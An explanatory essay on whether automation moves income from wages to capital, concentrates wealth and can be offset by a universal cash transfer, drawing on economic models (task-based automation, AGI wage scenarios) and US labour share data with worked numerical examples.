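# Automation, profits and wealth concentration, and whether a universal cash transfer offsets it

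## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Automation is the use of machines and software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. A universal transfer is an equal, regular and unconditional cash payment to every member of a population; universal basic income is its best-known form. The most familiar argument for such payments is that they reduce poverty, but another concerns who owns firms. When machines take over work, money that firms used to pay as wages becomes profit, which belongs to the firms' owners. Few people own much of these firms, so on this view wealth will become concentrated among a few people unless everyone receives a share.

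Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Firms that supply goods and services automate part of their work.
2. A larger part of their revenue becomes profit, and a smaller part goes to wages.
3. The profits go to people who are already wealthy.
4. These owners save a larger part of their income than workers do.
5. The owners' wealth therefore grows faster than everyone else's.
6. An equal payment to every person counteracts this.

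It is true by definition that income from production goes either to labour or to capital, and that the capital part belongs to the owners of capital. The rest of the argument depends on how much firms automate, how far wages lag behind output, how few the owners are and how much they save. These are empirical matters, and the answers differ between countries and decades. In *Without the right policies, automation risks the transfer of income from labour*, Carys Roberts of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, estimated the wages attached to technically automatable jobs at £290 billion, a third of all UK earnings in 2017. Roberts expected only some of that sum to end up as profit, since automation also creates jobs and raises some wages.

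The fifth step does not follow from the four before it. A fortune's growth rate is the saving added to it divided by its size. Someone with almost no wealth can double it with modest saving, while a billionaire who saves most of a large income may add only a few per cent. The British economist James Meade made this point in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) and concluded that some forces always make fortunes more equal while others make them less equal. Which forces are stronger is again an empirical question. The sixth step is a claim about policy, and it is hard to assess without knowing whether "this" means the shift in income or the concentration of wealth.

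### Income, wealth and the return that links them

Income is a flow, the amount a person or a country receives over a year. Wealth is a stock, the value of what they own at one moment, less their debts. Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), uses "capital" and "wealth" as synonyms for all non-human assets that people can own and trade, such as houses, land, shares, machinery and patents. He excludes skills and education because nobody can permanently sell them.

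The labour share is the fraction of income or output that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share, κ (kappa), is the rest, made up of profits, interest and rents. Gross measures also include depreciation, the wear and tear on buildings and machines, in the capital share, although it is nobody's income. Piketty puts depreciation at roughly 10 per cent of GDP in most countries. At that rate, if capital takes 40 out of a gross output of 100, the gross capital share is 40 per cent, while the net share is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent.

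The return on capital is a year's capital income as a percentage of the capital's value. κ is this return multiplied by the ratio of capital to income, so if capital is worth five years of income and earns 8 per cent, κ is 40 per cent. κ can rise because the same capital earns more or because there is more capital. The difference matters for the fifth step because, in the theoretical model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation concentrates ownership by raising the return, which lets people who already hold wealth add to it faster.

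Some of the return may be economic rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in use. The classic example is the income from a well-placed plot of land. Another is profit from market power, which Nicholas Kaldor (1956) defined as the excess of the actual profit margin over the margin under perfect competition. The owner would keep supplying the resource without the rent, so a tax only on rent discourages investment less than a tax on all capital income.

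The saving rate is the fraction of income that a person does not consume. It depends on whether income includes unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Suppose a company founder earns a salary of $20 million and spends $10 million in a year when the founder's shares gain $1 billion. The founder's saving rate is 50 per cent if income excludes the gain and 99 per cent if income includes it.

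### Ten owners and ninety others

A simple example is an economy of 100 people who all earn the same wage. The richest ten own 80 per cent of the capital, the other ninety own the rest, and all capital earns the same return. Output, net of depreciation, is 100. Firms then automate, and output rises to 120. Total wages don't change, so the whole gain goes to capital.

| | Before automation | After automation |
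|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 (κ = 40%) | 60 (κ = 50%) |
| Income of the top ten | 6 + 32 = 38 (38%) | 6 + 48 = 54 (45%) |
| Income of the other ninety | 54 + 8 = 62 (62%) | 54 + 12 = 66 (55%) |
| Gini coefficient of income | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The two income rows list wages first and capital income second. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. When there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same income, it equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of people.

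The ninety gain 4 in amount and lose 7 percentage points in share. Anyone who objects to the right-hand column has to object to people falling behind, since nobody in it has become poorer. (Automation can also lower wages outright, in which case the ninety might lose on both counts.)

A short formula generates the percentages:

top income share = n(1 − κ) + sκ

Here n is the group's share of people and s its share of capital. The first term is the group's part of wages and the second its part of capital income. With n = 0.1 and s = 0.8, a capital share of 0.4 gives 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38, and a capital share of 0.5 gives 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The formula can be rearranged as n + (s − n)κ, so each extra percentage point of κ adds 0.7 percentage points to the income share of the top 10 per cent. If ownership were equal, s would equal n, and the top share would stay at 10 per cent whatever the value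 of κ. Writers on all sides accept this, and Piketty remarks that if workers owned equal shares of the capital, virtually no one would care how earnings divide between profits and wages.

The formula is a special case of one that Meade used, i = p(1 − q) + lq, where q is the fraction of personal income that comes from work, and p and l are the rich group's shares of property income and of earnings. When wages are equal, l equals n, which gives the version above. Meade estimated that the richest 5 per cent in Britain received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of earnings in 1959. If automation cut q from 85 to 75 per cent, their share of all income would rise from 24 to 29 per cent.

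Equal wages are the least realistic assumption in the hundred-person example, and they exaggerate how much automation raises the top ten's share of income. Suppose the top ten also earned 30 per cent of all wages. Their income share would start higher, at 50 per cent, but automation would raise it only to 55 per cent, because their losses as earners would partly offset their gains as owners. In the United States, according to *Homoploutia* (2020), an increasing percentage of people with high capital incomes also have high labour incomes.

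Branko Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, used 138 household surveys from seventeen rich countries to measure how much the overlap and the spread of wages matter. He split the Gini coefficient into a part due to wages and a part due to capital income. A concentrated source of income raises inequality only if the people who receive it are also rich overall. Unemployment benefits are even more concentrated than capital income, yet they reduce inequality because they go to people with little other income. At average values for rich countries, each extra percentage point of capital share raised the Gini by about 0.0016. In the hundred-person economy, the Gini rises by 0.007, more than four times as much. The survey figure is probably somewhat low, since rich households often refuse to answer surveys or understate their capital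 income. US tax records also show a closer match between large capital incomes and large total incomes than the surveys do.

In *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, Erik Bengtsson and Daniel Waldenström stress that the link between the capital share and inequality depends on technology, the make-up of personal incomes and institutions, all of which change over time. They found that across fifteen advanced economies a higher capital share usually went with a higher income share for the top 1 per cent. Milanovic contrasts this with a study by Maura Francese and Carlos Mulas-Granados, which used data from forty-three countries since the 1970s, found a negligible effect and attributed most of the rise in inequality to wages. So the formula gives the right direction for an economy with concentrated ownership, but is a poor guide to the size of the effect in any actual country.

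It also leaves out an effect that works in the opposite direction, because it holds the share s at 0.8 before and after automation, while the worry about wealth is that s will rise. Moll and colleagues consider the effect of a higher κ at fixed ownership small compared with both the data and the changes in ownership that their own model generates. Assuming equal returns is another simplification. In Meade's British figures, the wealthiest 5 per cent owned 75 per cent of personal property in 1960, but the top 5 per cent received 92 per cent of property income in 1959, partly because large owners could take and spread more risk.

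### Three claims and two meanings of "offset"

In Piketty's account, the fear that a small owning class will take an ever larger share of output goes back to David Ricardo, who had landowners in mind, and Karl Marx, who meant industrial capitalists. The modern argument combines ideas from people who were working on rather different problems.

Kaldor supplied the two classes of income, wages and profits, each with its own saving rate. In his model, saving out of profits is high even if shareholders are not especially rich, because companies retain much of what they earn. Investment determines the profit share, and machines that replace workers play no part. If workers save nothing and owners save half of profits, an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output must have profits equal to 40 per cent of output. Kaldor overlooked that workers who save come to own capital themselves. The Italian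 economist Luigi Pasinetti corrected this in 1962 without overturning Kaldor's main result, as *L. L. Pasinetti* (Kregel, 1971) recounts.

Meade thought it "possible, though not certain" that automation would reduce the share of output going to wages. In the extreme case, "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners", and everyone else competes for jobs as their servants. Piketty's argument is mainly about wealth and doesn't require automation. When the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy, heirs need to save only part of their capital income for their fortunes to grow faster than everyone's earnings.

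These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The first is that income shifts from labour to capital. In the hundred-person economy, this happens with no change in who owns what. The second is that wealth concentrates, which requires owners to save enough of the extra income. The economist Debraj Ray objected to Piketty that owners who consumed all of their returns would accumulate nothing. Milanovic answers that capitalists are capitalists because they reinvest, which is a fair description of the type but leaves open how much actual owners save. The third claim is that demand falls short because owners save so much that firms cannot sell everything the economy can produce. This claim shares the fourth step with the argument about wealth, but the rest of its reasoning is different. Meade set it aside by assuming that monetary and budgetary policy would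 keep everyone employed, and Kaldor's model also starts from full employment, so a person can accept everything they wrote about distribution and still reject the claim about demand.

"Offset" also has two meanings. It can mean evening out incomes, which in the example would bring the top ten's share of income from 45 per cent back to 38, or evening out ownership, which would bring their share of capital below 80 per cent. Taxes and payments could do the first without the second. Meade wrote that redistribution could equalise incomes but "would not directly equalise property ownership". This mattered to him because property gives its owner bargaining strength and independence that a payment from the state does not. Someone with savings can refuse a bad employer for a while, while someone living on a transfer has to keep qualifying for it. That objection has less force against an unconditional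 payment, though a government could still cut one.

Milanovic also prefers spreading ownership to relying on taxes on capital, but treats the two as complements. Meade, too, came to support a payment to everyone. The "social dividend" he proposed in the 1970s and 1980s would have paid out part of the nation's capital income in equal amounts. Meade's *On Citizen's Income and related topics*, a posthumous compilation, describes him as one of the last century's most distinguished supporters of a citizen's income.

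## How automation moves income from wages to capital

In the hundred-person economy, total wages stayed at 60 while output rose from 100 to 120, so the whole gain from automation went to capital. Automation can also raise or lower total wages. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, so the result depends on how much automation raises output and how much it reduces the labour share.

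### Tasks, machines and total wages

Economists often use a task model to study how automation moves income from wages to capital. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a compact version. In its example, making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. The model puts the tasks in a row, starting with those where machines compare best with people. Capital does every task up to some point in the row, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point further along, so capital takes over tasks people used to do.

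Workers lose the automated tasks, which lowers the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more of the work that people still do. This is the productivity effect. In this model, the labour share of an automating industry always falls, however easily capital replaces labour, but total wages can rise or fall. In the hundred-person economy, the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, and wages stay at 60 only because output reaches 120. Wages would have fallen to 55 if output had reached 110, and risen to 65 if it had reached 130.

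The productivity effect depends on how much money firms save by replacing people. A machine that barely outperforms the workers it replaces saves little, so it displaces them without adding much to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. On their account, these machines threaten wages more than highly productive ones do. Firms also save more when the workers they replace are expensive. Ageing has made production workers scarce in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and they suggest that this might be why automation seems to have had better effects there than in the United States.

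If displacement were automation's only lasting effect on the labour share, that share should be very small after two centuries. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that it survived because new tasks emerged that people do better than machines, which raises both the labour share and total wages. Between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in American farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour. But activity was moving to industry, where the labour share was already higher and rose from 47 to 55 per cent by 1890. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if they balance automation.

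The amount of new work is hard to measure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about three-fifths of American workers in 2018 had job titles introduced since 1940, but a new title can cover old activities. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If new jobs only recombine basic tasks like these, a machine that can do every basic task can also do the new jobs, and new work would stop protecting the labour share.

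Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated both effects on the labour share for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced total wages per head by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised them by 0.47 per cent, so the two effects almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced them by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised them by only 0.35 per cent. When an industry's labour share fell by more than changes in wages and the price of capital could explain, Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the difference as displacement. They checked the results against direct measures of automation and new tasks, but the method assumes competitive markets. If firms in an industry had raised their profit margins, it would count the resulting fall in the labour share as displacement too.

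### What more capital does to the shares

Firms also accumulate more capital of the kinds they already have. What this does to the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The usual formula for output Y, with K for capital, L for labour and a for the weight on capital, holds this elasticity constant:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

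If firms pay for each hour of work and each machine what the last one adds to output, the ratio of capital income to wages is

κ/(1−κ) = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Doubling capital therefore multiplies this ratio by 2^((σ−1)/σ), which is 0.63 when σ is 0.6 and 1.26 when σ is 1.5. The table shows the effect of doubling capital in the hundred-person economy before automation, with the number of workers and the technology unchanged.

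| | Output | Wages | Capital income | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Capital doubles, σ = 0.6 | 127.2 | 89.6 | 37.6 | 30% |
| Capital doubles, σ = 1 | 132.0 | 79.2 | 52.8 | 40% |
| Capital doubles, σ = 1.5 | 134.5 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 46% |

Wages rise in every case because each worker has more equipment. When σ is 0.6, doubling the capital stock lowers the owners' total income because the return on each unit falls by more than half. So accumulation by itself raises the capital share only if σ is above one.

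Most of the evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two methodological weaknesses. At 0.3, doubling the capital would cut capital's share of income, κ, from 40 to 12 per cent.

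A low elasticity is less reassuring for workers than it looks, because it means only that adding more of the same capital won't raise the capital share. Automation changes a, the weight on capital, which the calculation holds fixed. A robot that takes over welding raises a, and that raises κ whether σ is 0.3 or 1.5. The K in these estimates also includes office buildings and lorries along with software, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that such a broad total reveals little about how easily AI in particular replaces people.

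### Tasks that still need people

Capital accumulation and automation have opposing effects on the split of income between wages and capital, because of the Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. When food costs a tenth as much, people don't eat ten times as much, so they spend more of their money on things that are still expensive to produce, which tend to require human labor.

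Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined this with the task model. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines do a fraction β of all tasks. Their formula then becomes

κ/(1−κ) = [β/(1−β)]² ÷ (K/L)

Suppose machines do half of the tasks and capital's share of income, κ, is one-third. If the automated share of tasks, β, rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the squared term, (β/(1−β))², rises from 1 to 16. If capital per worker also grows sixteenfold, the automated tasks become so cheap that κ stays at one-third. If capital per worker grows only fourfold, κ rises to two-thirds. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and labour still ends up with about two-thirds of income while doing a shrinking fraction of the tasks.

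*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in the United States in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. If the task figures are even roughly right, this large increase in automation moved fairly little income from wages to capital. Those figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

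In these projections, the capital share depends on whether people are still needed for the last few tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, because machine work becomes almost free and only human work stays scarce. If machines take over every task, it rises to 100 per cent. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never disappears, the capital share stays at a little over a third. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues past trends, economic growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which case applies.

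### When no such task remains

Korinek and Suh study progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can handle steadily more complex tasks over time. Machines eventually perform all human tasks if there is a limit to how complex those tasks can be. Otherwise, some tasks always remain out of reach.

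In Korinek and Suh's model, one unit of capital can replace one unit of labour in any task that machines can do. While the share of tasks machines can do is below K/(K+L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. Above that threshold, there is too little human-only work to employ everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines and everyone earns what an equivalent machine earns. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's example with these quantities, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent while almost a tenth of tasks still need people.

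They simulated four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages almost keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; growth reaches 18% a year |
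| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because capital accumulates enough to make labour scarce again. The outcome depends on how fast firms automate relative to saving. Korinek and Suh derive how fast automation can go before wages stop growing, assuming that some tasks always remain unautomated. With the values in their simulations, wages eventually stagnate if firms automate more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages keep growing, but more slowly than output. At 12 per cent, for instance, wages grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. The 2024 text has the labour share approaching one in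 this range, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates. Below 9 per cent, the labour share settles at a constant level.

In Korinek and Suh's model, saving supports wages, at least while some tasks still need people. This complicates the argument for a universal transfer, which treats saving by wealthy owners as the reason wealth concentrates. Once no task needs people, more saving no longer supports wages. Labour and capital then earn the same per unit, so labour's share of income is L/(K+L), where L is the amount of labour and K the amount of capital, and this share falls as machines are added.

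Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also concludes that labour's share of income goes to zero after AGI, but expects wages to be higher, on average, than before AGI. Wages would no longer rise as the economy grows, and people would earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Korinek and Suh add that society could choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs.

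### Whether a lower labour share can raise wages

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the economy as it is now. They start from the identity w = λy, where w is the hourly wage, λ the labour share and y output per hour. Now let technology vary λ while capital per worker stays the same. If λ is zero, workers get nothing, however much the economy produces. If λ is close to one, workers get nearly everything, but production makes little use of capital and output may be low. The wage peaks where a 1 per cent cut in the labour share raises output per hour by exactly 1 per cent:

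1/λ + ∂(ln y)/∂λ = 0

Under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, y depends only on λ and capital per worker. The labour share that maximises wages therefore depends only on capital per worker. A further condition on how output responds to λ ensures that wages have a single peak. When the actual labour share is above the wage-maximising level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage.

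Autor and Kausik then fitted the constant-elasticity formula to data for the United States since 1954 and eleven other rich countries since 1995. In all twelve, they found that the labour share was above the level at which wages peak. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent, raises wages by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

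The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the estimate depends on the unit used to measure capital. When the elasticity is one (their American estimate is 0.92), their formula implies that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises wages by λ ln k − 1 per cent, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, ln k is 5.3 and wages rise by 2.2 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, ln k is −1.6 and wages fall by 2 per cent, even though the economy is the same. Removing this dependence would require knowing how much capital it takes to replace an hour of labour in the tasks that firms are about to automate, and national totals don't contain that information.

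The result also depends on restrictive assumptions. It assumes perfect competition, in which no firm can hold its price above cost, and Autor and Kausik say they would expect wages to fall if market power is what lowers the labour share. It also assumes constant returns, which fits AI poorly because a developer spends a great deal on training a model and much less on serving one more customer. The result concerns average wages, and Autor and Kausik accept that wages could fall in some sectors and that a falling labour share increases inequality, because ownership of capital is uneven. Even if they are right about all twelve countries, they have answered the fear that automation makes workers poorer on average but have not refuted the claim that it concentrates wealth.

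### Ordinary returns, rents and prices

The capital share κ includes the return investors require to supply capital, plus any economic rent. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, separated the two for American companies outside finance. Barkai calculated capital costs by multiplying the value of the companies' capital by the return investors required, then measured pure profit as the income left after labour and capital costs.

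Between 1984 and 2014, the share of companies' output going to labour fell by 11 per cent and the share going to capital costs fell by 22 per cent, according to the published figures in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*. If companies had mainly been replacing workers with machines, one would expect the capital share to have risen. Instead, the share going to pure profits rose to make up the difference. In an earlier draft, Barkai (2018), the estimated rise was more than 14 percentage points, worth over $1.2 trillion in 2014. Pure profit is what remains after labour and capital costs, so it is overstated if the accounts leave out capital such as a brand or a well-trained organisation. The figures therefore don't prove monopoly, but they fit badly with the idea that machines alone took the income.

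The labour share can fall even when no firm replaces workers with machines. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used American census data on individual firms since 1982 and found that sales had become concentrated in a few highly productive "superstar" firms. The labour share fell mainly because sales moved between firms, and it changed much less within the typical firm. Suppose one firm pays out 70 per cent of its revenue as wages and another pays out 50 per cent. If their sales are equal, the overall labour share is 60 per cent. If the second firm wins three-quarters of the market, the overall share falls to 55 per cent. Whether that firm's profits are rent depends on whether it then keeps its prices low or uses its position to raise them.

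Who gains from automation depends on what is scarce. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for a tax return and spends $70 on wages and $30 on capital, including an ordinary return. If AI takes over most of the work, wages drop to $10, the AI service costs $10, and capital still costs $30, for a total of $50. If no rival has the technology, the firm can keep charging $100 and make $50 of pure profit. If every rival can buy the same service, the price falls to $50 and clients get the gain. An AI developer with no competitors could raise its charge from $10 to nearly $60 and take most of the gain itself. If several developers compete but chips are in short supply, the gain goes to chip owners.

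Computing power may earn very high returns at first, but Korinek and Suh expect these to fall to the level of other capital once firms have built enough of it, which could take a long time. Land and minerals can keep earning high returns because nobody can make more of them. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise for ever, but they peak after about ten years if the model includes a fixed resource that receives 10 per cent of output.

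Jones and Tonetti's model includes an extreme case of gains going to customers. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If the tasks it performs became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent (with an elasticity of 0.5), but software's share of GDP would fall to zero, so all of the gain would go to everyone else. AI developers can't let prices fall that far because they have to recover the cost of training.

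Lower prices spread the gains from automation more widely than profits do. In the hundred-person economy, the richest ten receive 80 per cent of any extra profit because they own 80 per cent of the capital. Before automation they have 38 per cent of income. If they save a larger share of it than others do, they account for less than 38 per cent of spending, and so get less than 38 per cent of the benefit when everything becomes cheaper.

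### When automation raises profits

A firm that automates before its rivals makes more profit, and so does anyone who owns something that automation requires and others cannot easily reproduce. Firms whose rivals can buy the same machines get at most a temporary gain. Owners as a group lose income if the elasticity σ is below one and capital accumulates much faster than machines take on new tasks, as in the case where σ is 0.6. How long high returns last depends partly on how strongly saving responds to them. In the model of Moll and colleagues, saving responds too weakly to bring returns back down.

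Competition between firms keeps margins low but doesn't stop the labour share from falling. In the tax-return example with competing firms, wages fall from 70 to 20 per cent of the price although no firm makes a pure profit. The effect on the whole economy's labour share depends on how clients spend the $50 they save. If they spend it on work that people do, labour recovers much of the lost share. If machines do that work too, the capital share keeps rising, and in an economy with no human tasks left it approaches 100 per cent even if every owner earns only an ordinary return.

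## What the labour share data show

In the hundred-person economy, automation cut the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent. The measured American labour share has fallen by about as much since 2000. But part of that fall comes from bookkeeping, and the rest could have causes other than automation.

### Three figures for the same country

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a quarterly labour share for the nonfarm business sector, which is workers' earnings divided by the value of what the sector produces. Earnings include wages, salaries and employers' contributions to benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The sector excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and owner-occupied housing. It produced about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025, so journalists who call the BLS figure a share of GDP are slightly wrong.

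The newsletter Popular Information puts this share at 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0 per cent for the third quarter and also calls it the lowest on record. Both reports can be right only if the BLS has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards. In the BLS's *Business Sector* (2026), a series that covers almost the same firms, the share fell at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent in the third quarter. A fall at the same rate here would put the revised second-quarter figure at about 53.4 per cent.

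Revisions of this size are common. Indeed Hiring Lab reported the BLS's first estimate of the share for early 2026 as 54.1 per cent, and Quartz (2026) reported a revised figure of 53.7 per cent in June. That revision of 0.4 points to a single quarter is nearly half as large as the fall over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which was about 0.9 points. The fall since 2000, of about ten points, is far larger than any of these revisions.

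The second official series divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all income from production in the country. It was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, discusses a chart with a third, lower figure, which puts wages and salaries without benefits at 41.2 per cent of GDP.

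| What counts as labour income | Divided by | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Output of nonfarm business | 53.0% |
| Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 49.6% |
| Employees' wages and salaries | GDP | 41.2% |

The first two series differ mainly in how they treat the self-employed. The BLS counts part of the income of a dentist with her own practice as pay, while the second series counts none of it as labour income. Two other differences partly offset each other. The second series includes government, which raises the share because government makes no profit in the national accounts, so pay is most of its measured output. It also includes owner-occupied housing, which lowers the share because it employs almost nobody.

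### How much the measurement disputes matter

A self-employed person's income pays for both their work and the capital they have put into the business, and no record separates the two. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein recalls that his meagre income as a self-employed musician felt like earnings. To divide such income, the BLS assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour of work as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees earn $40 an hour. A shopkeeper who works 2,000 hours a year and makes $60,000 is then counted as earning $80,000 from work and losing $20,000 on capital. A law partner who works the same hours and makes $800,000 is counted as earning $80,000 from work and $720,000 from capital.

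*The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, attributes about a third of the BLS figure's fall until then to this procedure. The procedure can't explain the fall in the other official series, which involves no such estimate. Employees' share of gross domestic income was 58 per cent in 1980, according to Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, quoted by the website Post Labor Investing (2026). It has fallen by more than eight points since.

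Owners who work in their own companies can also choose whether to take their pay as salary or profit. An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay again on dividends, so a working owner often pays less tax by taking a salary. A "pass-through" business pays no corporate tax, and its owners report the profit on their personal tax returns. They can often save payroll tax by taking less salary and more profit. The tax authority requires them to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", which Platypus Economics, another newsletter, describes as a loose idea.

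The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made pass-throughs more attractive. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) estimated what the labour share would have been if businesses had chosen the same legal forms as before the act. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research says that the corporate labour share has fallen from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent since about 1980, and attributes 32 per cent of this fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to pass-throughs. Most of the labour income counted as profit is in professional services, finance and health care, so manufacturing and superstar firms account for more of the remaining fall. The correction raises the measured labour share but does not make American incomes more equal, because pass-through owners are mostly at the top of the income distribution.

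Depreciation matters because both official series are gross. The gross labour share equals the net share multiplied by one minus the fraction of output that goes on depreciation. At a net share of about 65 per cent, each extra point of depreciation lowers the gross share by about 0.65 points, even if the division of net income between workers and owners stays the same. But employees' share of gross domestic income has fallen from 58 to 49.6 per cent since 1980. To explain that whole fall, depreciation would have had to more than double, from Piketty's 10 per cent of output to 23 per cent.

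The accounting treatment of software and research is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. American statisticians used to treat a company's spending on them as a running cost, like electricity. They now treat it as investment, which adds to measured output, and they credit the addition to capital. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60 and firms spend 5 on software. Under the newer rule, output is 105 and the labour share drops from 60 to 57.1 per cent, with no change in anyone's pay. The statisticians also applied the rule to past years, so the growth of such spending, rather than the switch itself, lowers the share over time. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), concluded that this treatment accounts for the entire long-run decline in the US labour share.

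That conclusion is consistent with a real decline in the labour share, because a company that owns valuable software earns income from it, and software is one of the main tools of automation. But the measured decline depends on an accounting convention that credits all of the added income to owners, although some of it may reach employees, for example through share options. The correction also overlaps with the one for depreciation. If the 5 spent on software only replaces obsolete programs, net output is 100 again and the net labour share is back at 60 per cent, so adding the two corrections together would count the same money twice.

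Matthew Rognlie, in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), found that the net capital share of seven large rich economies had risen since 1948, and that the whole rise came from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's share had fallen and then recovered. The extra income went to homeowners and landlords and had little to do with machines. This is a serious objection to Piketty's account of capital, but it has less force against the evidence from the BLS series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing and has fallen anyway. In the series based on gross domestic income, employees' share falls by a little over half a point if housing takes one more point of national income.

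### Import duties and the years since ChatGPT

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the forecaster Joel Prakken objects to the BLS including taxes on production and imports in output when it calculates the labour share. If a shop pays $20 of duty on a coat and adds $20 to the price, the sector's measured output includes the $20, but neither workers nor owners receive it. Prakken therefore subtracts these taxes from output. His corrected labour share is about 61 per cent, so each extra 1 per cent of output that goes to these taxes lowers the published share by about 0.6 percentage points. Prakken considers the correction important now because customs duties have surged.

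The corrected share still falls from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, so Prakken accepts the long decline. But the correction removes any decline since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly and are quickly getting cheaper, Prakken expects a falling labour share to be the "surefire marker" of their adoption, but hasn't seen one.

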